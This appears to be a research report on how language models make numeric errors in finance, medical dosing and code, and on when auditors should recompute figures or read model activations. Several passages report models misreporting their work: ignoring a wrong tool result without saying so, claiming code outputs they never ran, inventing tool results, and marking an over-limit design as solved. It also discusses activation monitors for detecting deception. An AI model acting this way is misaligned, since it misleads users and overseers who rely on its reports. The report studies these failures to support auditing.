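| Wrong value | Uses an outdated weight of 80 kg | 4.0 mL | 18% too much |
| Wrong formula | Multiplies by 2 instead of dividing | 13.6 mL | 4 times too much |
| Wrong unit | Reads milligrams as micrograms | 0.0034 mL | 1,000 times too little |
| Wrong arithmetic | Forgets a carry in the daily total | 6.3 mL a day | 7% too little |
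| Wrong copying | Drops the decimal point | 34 mL | 10 times too much |

Research on number encodings has helped explain only one of these kinds of error, the forgotten carry. In the other four rows, the model calculates correctly with the numbers it has. With the outdated weight, for example, 0.1 × 80 is 8, so a detector for arithmetic errors would not flag it.

Even the carry would be low-risk for this patient under the noise formula of Wen and colleagues, because the carry potential is 1.6, far from a whole number. The carry would be riskier for a patient who weighs 65 kg, because 6.5 + 6.5 = 13.0 lies exactly on a carry threshold. However, the formula is only a rough guide for sums this short.

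### Finance: mostly the wrong data

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest breakdowns of errors by cause. It tested models on 3,350 questions, such as what IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets was between 2019 and 2021. The models had to find the formula and the data themselves, and even the best system answered only about 40% of the questions correctly.

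The researchers then took 100 failures from each of three agents, which could search the web repeatedly and run Python. The agents used Qwen3.6-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each failure, the researchers recorded the first error:

| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong value, missing value or wrong period | 80.1% |
| Wrong formula | 8.6% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
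| Wrong arithmetic, including premature rounding | 2.7% |
| Wrong result reported, such as an intermediate value | 1.0% |

This method can undercount arithmetic errors, because if an agent copies the wrong table entry and later miscalculates, only the first mistake counts. When Yang and colleagues supplied the formula and the data, accuracy generally exceeded 80% for indicators based on company accounts or economic statistics. It was much lower for indicators based on price histories, which often require calculations over a moving window of dates. So some calculation errors remain even when the data is correct.

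Totals can also go wrong after a model has recorded every transaction correctly. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models invoices, bank statements and other documents from fictional businesses, and asked them to write the bookkeeping entries and then a balance sheet. The best model's balance sheet was exactly right 46% of the time.

The researchers also used an accounting program to calculate balance sheets from each model's entries. For four of the six models, these were correct 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the models' own balance sheets. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were correct 6.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those calculated from its entries. GPT-5's balance sheets were much more consistent with its entries.

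This gap doesn't prove that the models add badly. In an example from Tumpati and colleagues, a model reports current assets of $48,500, but its own entries add up to $51,300. A single missed carry would make the total wrong by a power of ten, such as $1,000. The $2,800 difference looks more like an omitted entry. *FinMaster* (2025) lists both kinds of error in older models: one added up a trial balance incorrectly, and another left accounts receivable out of total assets.

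Telling the models how far each section of the balance sheet was from their own entries raised the share of exact balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. But smaller models then became worse at noticing documents that contradicted each other. Correct amounts can also be hard to check because a model may cite the wrong documents, as Gemini 3 Flash did in tests for 52% of the entries with the right account and amount.

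Rounding can make an answer wrong even when the method is right. *XFinBench* (2025) describes rounding in intermediate steps as one of two main reasons for wrong financial calculations by OpenAI's o1, an older model. The other was using a wrong or incomplete formula. For example, $100,000 earning 5% a year, compounded monthly, grows to about $447,000 in 30 years. The monthly rate is 0.4167%, and rounding it to 0.42% gives about $452,000 instead.

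Newer models still fail at much ordinary accounting work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, with access to spreadsheets, accounting software and code execution. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of the annotated failures in the three best models, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many were arithmetic errors.

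*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), from the software vendor DualEntry, reports higher scores on the vendor's own 101 tasks, with 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 78.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It breaks the results down by area of accounting, not by cause of error.

A correct figure can also become wrong later. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 typed most of the key values in its financial spreadsheets as fixed numbers instead of formulas. If someone changes an assumption, such as the growth rate, those values stay the same.

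### Medical calculations and doses

Much of the research on medical arithmetic uses MedCalc-Bench, a test based on 55 calculators that doctors use, for example to estimate kidney function or convert a dose from one steroid to another. The model has to find the values it needs in a patient's notes.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed faulty cases from the test and counted each type of error on the remaining 940. The table groups their counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by the five causes. In the first column, the model wrote out its reasoning without help. In the second, it received relevant formulas and wrote Python code for the calculation:

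| Cause | Without help | With formulas and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or misinterpreted value | 914 (37%) | 591 (60%) |
| Wrong formula or patient adjustment | 905 (37%) | 213 (22%) |
| Wrong unit | 204 (8%) | 83 (8%) |
| Wrong arithmetic | 426 (17%) | 74 (8%) |
| Wrong rounding | 11 (0.4%) | 22 (2%) |

One answer could contain several errors. Another language model categorized them, and its average agreement with experts on arithmetic errors was only 74%, so small differences in the table don't mean much. The large changes are more informative. Formulas and Python greatly reduced the errors they were meant to prevent, but had much less effect on errors in interpreting the patient's notes.

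*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that including the formula in the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on MedCalc-Bench from 51.9% to 81.5%. The paper attributes about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and 3 to 5 to reading values. The arithmetic figure may be too high because it comes from comparing mid-range models with GPT-5.2, which may also be better at reading the notes.

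The same audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own code. One calculator converted a unit by multiplying when it should have divided, and another used a threshold of 19 instead of 20. A misspelled variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score. The benchmark may therefore have marked some correct answers wrong.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method that separates reading from calculating. GPT-5.5 wrote a Python program for each calculator, and a smaller model filled in the patient's values. This gave the right answer in 86.7% of 1,100 cases. Of the 146 failures, 80 involved a wrong filled-in value, and the other 66 occurred even though the values were right.

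One of those 66 was a steroid dose. The program had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone into dexamethasone. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone", found that word inside "hydrocortisone", and used the conversion for the wrong drug:

162.935 × 0.75/25 = 4.89 mg

The benchmark's answer is 6.029 mg, so the program's dose is about 19% too low, although its arithmetic is correct. The benchmark's answer is also slightly too low. The standard equivalence of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone gives a conversion factor of 0.0375 and a dose of 6.110 mg, while a factor of 0.037 gives 6.029 mg. The reference program seems to shorten the factor before multiplying, which fits an intermediate rounding error that Krohn-Grimberghe found in the benchmark's steroid calculator.

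Questions about real doses often require a decision as well as a number. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about two common painkillers. The models answered 44.8% to 62.2% correctly and approved 14.0% to 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibited. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total was 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. Its addition was correct, but it did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

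Including the dosing rules in the prompt improved accuracy in all eight models. For GPT-5.6-terra, the newest, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%. But six of the eight became worse at recognizing when a question lacked necessary information, such as the time of the last dose.

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots in mid-2025 on antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure. On average, 63% of the recommendations agreed with the medical literature. The researchers also mention occasional arithmetic errors. In one, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day for a 10 kg child and wrote that this was 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7.

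This is probably a unit error, although the researchers treat it as a mathematical one. Dividing 320 and 400 mg by 24 hours gives 13.3 and 16.7 mg per hour for the whole child, so Claude's numbers are correct in milligrams per hour and lack only the division by body weight. The recommended dose was a more serious problem, since even its upper end was half the lowest dose supported by the literature.

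### Code: the program adds correctly, but adds the wrong things

A computer almost never makes a carry error when it runs a program, and numeric errors in code are usually in the instructions. In Python, for example, range(1, 12) runs from 1 to 11 because it excludes the end value. A program that uses it to add up twelve monthly payments of $250 leaves out December and returns $2,750 instead of $3,000. Of the five causes, this is a wrong formula, since the program adds the other eleven payments correctly.

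There is little good evidence on how often language models write code with such faults. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 errors in code from seven models, but every one of those errors stopped the code from compiling or made it fail while running. The paper therefore doesn't cover faults like the loop that leaves out December, which compiles and runs without an error.

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (November 2026) draws on code repositories, conversations with AI models and interviews with developers. It reports 44 cases of missing edge-case handling and 77 problems with modelling, parsing or handling data, compared with 201 build, compilation and static errors. Off-by-one errors and wrong units could fall under either of the first two categories, but so could many faults unrelated to numbers.

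In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), control-flow mistakes made up 48% of the bugs in GPT-4o's Java code and 31% of those in Llama 3.2 90B's. Both models are now old, and loop-boundary errors are only one kind of control-flow mistake. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), such studies are hard to combine because many define their own categories and similar defects can have different names in different programming languages.

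The medical calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote provide more direct evidence, because each program had to produce a specific number. When Zhong and colleagues gave the programs the correct inputs, the first versions got 74.5% of the cases right. With calculator rules from the web and up to four rounds of repair, accuracy rose to 94.9%. The remaining faults involved units, rounding, date boundaries, output formats and choosing the wrong branch of a formula, but the researchers don't count each type separately.

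The number of program faults is also uncertain. An accuracy of 94.9% leaves about 56 failures in 1,100 cases, fewer than the 66 failures attributed to the programs when the smaller model supplied the inputs. At least ten of those 66 must therefore have another cause, perhaps inputs with the right value in a format the program couldn't handle.

Models also make numeric errors when they predict what a program will do without running it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts these errors into nine categories, including arithmetic, indexing and misjudged loop conditions. Models also miscount the length of lists, which often leads to off-by-one errors. Miscounting might involve internal counting mechanisms like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the categories are based on the models' written reasoning, which isn't enough to establish this.

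### How much is arithmetic, and is the share falling?

In the newer finance studies that give a breakdown, arithmetic accounts for only a few percent of failures. It was the first error in 2.7% of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined and caused 5 of 100 failures in *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test on financial documents with text and images. Earlier figures are higher. *FinMMR* (2025) attributes 32 of 100 failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to numerical computation, and computation errors made up 17% of all errors by Llama 3.1 8B on medical calculations.

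These figures alone don't establish a trend, because the studies used different questions and counted errors differently. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), which uses questions from exams for financial analysts, found that more advanced models made calculation errors less often. When Wang and colleagues gave a model the formulas but no way to run code, calculation was the first step to fail in 31.9% of its wrong answers, compared with 3.2% when it could run code.

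The share is therefore probably falling, partly because models now hand the arithmetic to a program. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, suggests that stronger models need this help less. A calculator raised GPT-5.2's overall score by only 2.1 points, and the main problem was choosing the right formula. But in *FinBalance*, several models from 2025 and 2026 still had trouble producing totals that matched their own entries.

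Even the newest models can calculate accurately and still give an unsound answer. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on problems about steel beams and spinning disks. When asked only for the load or speed at which these would fail, every model had a median error of at most 0.014%. Yet three models accepted beam loads 10% to 30% above the limit. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit and still marked the problem as solved. The same model rejected every impossible design when asked only whether the design was possible.

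None of these studies reports what share of errors in code are arithmetic. The studies of dosing advice, as distinct from those of medical calculators, don't report this share either.

Even where a study reports the share of errors that are arithmetic, number circles could explain only some of those errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found that arithmetic errors on medical calculations often involved powers and logarithms of decimal numbers, but research on number circles has mostly examined whole-number addition. The 2.7% in *FinDeepIndicator* also includes premature rounding and accumulated loss of precision, so addition errors must make up a smaller share.

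## When should an auditor read activations rather than recompute the number?

An auditor who has the inputs and the formula should recompute the number. For example, a spreadsheet can total 40 invoice lines in a fraction of a second, exactly and without access to the model that reported the total. A probe requires the model's activations, and it still misses some wrong totals and flags some correct ones. Reading activations is only worth considering for errors that recomputation misses, or when there is nothing to recompute.

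### What calculators fix, and what they leave

Models can also use a calculator themselves. Bie and colleagues included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it was the only system they tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100% on long sums. It usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers. Its errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Bie and colleagues don't say how many errors there were, and their grading may have missed some because it accepted any response that contained the correct sum.

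An auditor can catch both kinds of error from a log of the tool calls. If the log contains no call, the model did the sum itself. If it contains one, a program can compare the tool's output with the reported figure, digit by digit.

Code execution helps less when the model has to work out what to calculate. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models received a patient's case and a medical formula and wrote a short program to apply it. Writing a program clearly improved the results of a model with 32 billion parameters compared with doing the arithmetic in text, but for a model with 7 billion, the difference was too uncertain to show any benefit. A small model may make enough mistakes translating the formula into code to cancel out the gain from exact arithmetic.

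*Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about documents. The model lists the facts it has found and writes an arithmetic expression, which a local program evaluates to 40 digits. But the model can still choose the wrong quantities, for example by treating a promised payment as one already made. Optional rules check for mistakes like this, but in the reported runs the system was allowed to return answers that these rules flagged.

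The auditor's own recomputation has the same weakness. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes took values from the wrong hospital admission or used a different version of a formula from the test's. The standard formula for kidney function, for example, has 2009 and 2021 versions. An auditor who reuses the model's inputs and formula will confirm the wrong answer, so a useful check has to start from the source documents.

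Models also claim to have run code when they haven't. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gives several examples. One model reported outputs of 3.87, 1.515 and 7.387, although its code would have returned about 4.63 for a time of two hours. Its multiple-choice answer was still marked correct. ClimateGPT-70B's reported figures differed from its code's real output only from the seventh digit on. The researchers found these discrepancies by running the code, which is again much simpler than examining activations.

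### Turning activations into text

Most of the new evidence on reading activations for audits comes from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

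‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require the auditor to decide in advance which quantity to look for. But the formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually got the general theme right even when the specifics were wrong. For example, a description might name a king whom the text doesn't mention but who belongs to the right dynasty. This is a serious drawback for checking figures, because a number is a specific detail.

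More training doesn't reliably keep unsupported details out of written descriptions of activations. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague.

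### Estimates with no stated inputs

Suppose a model outputs an estimate of $2 million for repairing a warehouse, with no explanation. An auditor can't recompute the figure without knowing what went into it, so information from the activations could be valuable.

The closest evidence concerns categories rather than amounts. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading that text. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. The activations therefore held information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

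But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B just by reading the text. For the warehouse, the auditor could likewise give the documents to a stronger model and ask it to make an independent estimate and list its assumptions. That estimate might also be wrong, but the auditor could check the assumptions.

### Quantities that the model never writes down

A model may use a number in a decision without stating it, and reading its activations can reveal that number. Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line is the best-tested example, because changing the count inside the model changed where the line ended. The researchers could check their reading by counting the characters. But if a model rejects a loan because of an unstated estimate of the applicant's future income, the auditor has no correct value to compare with the reading.

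Such cases may become more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools for reading intermediate steps are improving too. In October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) described a new version of a method that translates activations into the concepts they represent. It fits a separate translation to each cluster of activations and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It recovered intermediate quantities more reliably than two earlier versions, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the result as preliminary.

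Bazzani and Mossing tested hidden reasoning on mathematics problems by telling Qwen3-8B to answer with only a number. They checked whether the autoencoder's description of the model's last activation mentioned a plausible technique, such as a particular formula. This is a lenient test, because the model may not have used that technique, and naming it doesn't show that the intermediate numbers were right. Scores rose early in training but later declined, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

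An auditor can often learn more about the loan decision by changing the application than by reading the hidden estimate. If raising the applicant's salary reverses the decision but changing the postcode doesn't, the auditor has learned something about what the model relied on.

### Working that doesn't match the computation

The most relevant arithmetic example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the model received a problem whose answer was 491 and a tool that wrongly returned 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already computed the answer and relied on that instead of the tool. A trace of the model's features supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92.

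Recomputing the answer would only have confirmed 491. Comparing the answer with the tool log would have shown the mismatch, but not its cause. The cause matters because a model that ignores its calculator will also do so when the calculator is right and its own answer is wrong. The case for reading activations in a numerical audit is strongest when an ordinary check has found a discrepancy and the auditor wants to know whether it will happen again. Even then, the auditor could instead run more problems with altered tool outputs and measure how often the model ignores them.

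The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, not before it. The researchers took this as a sign that the model noticed the discrepancy afterwards rather than planning to mislead. Accusing a model of lying based on one such description would be risky.

A model's written steps sometimes reflect its computation. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) examined older models on arithmetic problems with several steps. The models hadn't found the answer when they first read the problem, but computed the intermediate results as they wrote the steps.

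Bazzani and Mossing tested two other kinds of mismatch. In one, Qwen3-8B had to retrieve a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and they kept only the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". But results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of their method. The test also can't show how often honest work would raise an alarm, because it included only invented results. If the auditor has a log of the failed tool call, that would be better evidence.

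The other test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The prompt contained 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. They established the true cause by removing the hint and asking again. An auditor who suspects that a figure in an email influenced a model's total can do the same.

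### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in which of the five causes of error they can catch: a wrong value, formula, unit, calculation or copy.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Causes it can catch | What a result is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Inputs and formula | Almost nothing per figure | Calculation and copying; the others only if the auditor returns to the source | Exact for that figure, if the inputs and formula are right |
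| Independent second model | Source documents and another model | One more answer per figure | All five, unless both models make the same mistake | Agreement is evidence, not proof |
| Test suite | Permission to query the model, and known answers | Mostly in writing the tests | Any cause the tests include | An error rate for similar inputs |
| Output confidence | Token probabilities or repeated answers | Low to moderate | Errors about which the model is uncertain | A warning |
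| Activation probe | Activations and labelled examples | Low per figure, plus training | Those in its training examples, so far mostly calculation | A warning |
| Activation descriptions | Activations and two trained copies of the model | Hundreds of tokens per activation | Possibly invented results and ignored tools | A hypothesis to test |
| Circuit analysis | Weights and activations | Weeks or months of expert work | Calculation errors in the tasks studied | An explanation; a guarantee only for some small networks |

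For most finished figures, recomputing from the source documents catches errors from the most causes with the least effort. A probe makes more sense when there are too many figures to trace to their sources and the auditor has to choose which ones to check first. Output confidence is an alternative for making that choice, and it is easier to obtain. Circuit analysis is too slow for individual figures, but auditors can use its findings to design a test suite. For example, the finding that certain code symbols disturb Claude's character count is a reason to include those symbols in the tests.

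### Closed weights, updates and split numbers

The last three methods in the table require access that customers of a closed model don't usually have. Bie and colleagues could still work out how Claude Opus 4.1 splits numbers by using Anthropic's token-counting service, where a number with d digits raised the count by d/3, rounded up. But they couldn't have used that service to train a probe. An auditor who needs the activations must either rely on the developer to examine them or choose a model with open weights.

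The auditor also needs access to each new version of the model, because an update can move the directions that a probe reads. After each update, the auditor has to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it. This gets harder as models improve, because wrong answers become rarer. Collecting 400 wrong answers takes about 40,000 sums if the model gets 1% of them wrong, and about four million if the next version gets 0.01% wrong.

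An autoencoder takes much more compute to retrain. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. It also reports that a typical description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this impractical and recommends confirming what the descriptions suggest with independent methods.

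Long numbers are also harder to check, because the model may split them into several tokens, and a probe at one token may detect only part of the number. Suppose the auditor checks every token and flags a number if any of its tokens is flagged. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of each other, the auditor will wrongly flag about 3% of correct three-token numbers and 7% of correct seven-token numbers.

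Averaging the activations over a passage reduces the number of readings, but it can hide a local error. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on such averages. Wider averages helped reveal invented results, which affected whole passages, but made it harder to find a secret word that appeared mainly at one point in the text. A single wrong digit would probably behave more like the secret word.

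Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors look for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, so their record doesn't show how well they would detect a wrong total.

### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks have long had to validate the models they use to estimate quantities such as credit losses. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their main guidance on this, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

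The guidance advises validators to assess whether a model's design is sound, but doesn't require evidence about its internal mechanism. It mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as options when examining the underlying theory is impractical. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring its performance over time.

The guidance doesn't treat simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, as a model. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover a language model that drafts a bank's accounts. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that such systems are still subject to the general expectations for risk management at banks.

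For the models it does cover, the guidance recognizes that vendors may not share their code, data or methods. It still advises banks to understand how a vendor's model works and to have someone inside or outside the bank validate it. It also calls for critical review by experts independent enough to challenge the model. If regulators applied the same principles to language models, a vendor's report on its model's activations wouldn't be enough, and the bank would need evidence that someone other than the vendor could check. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that, as of July, the regulators planned to request public comments on banks' use of generative AI but had not yet done so.
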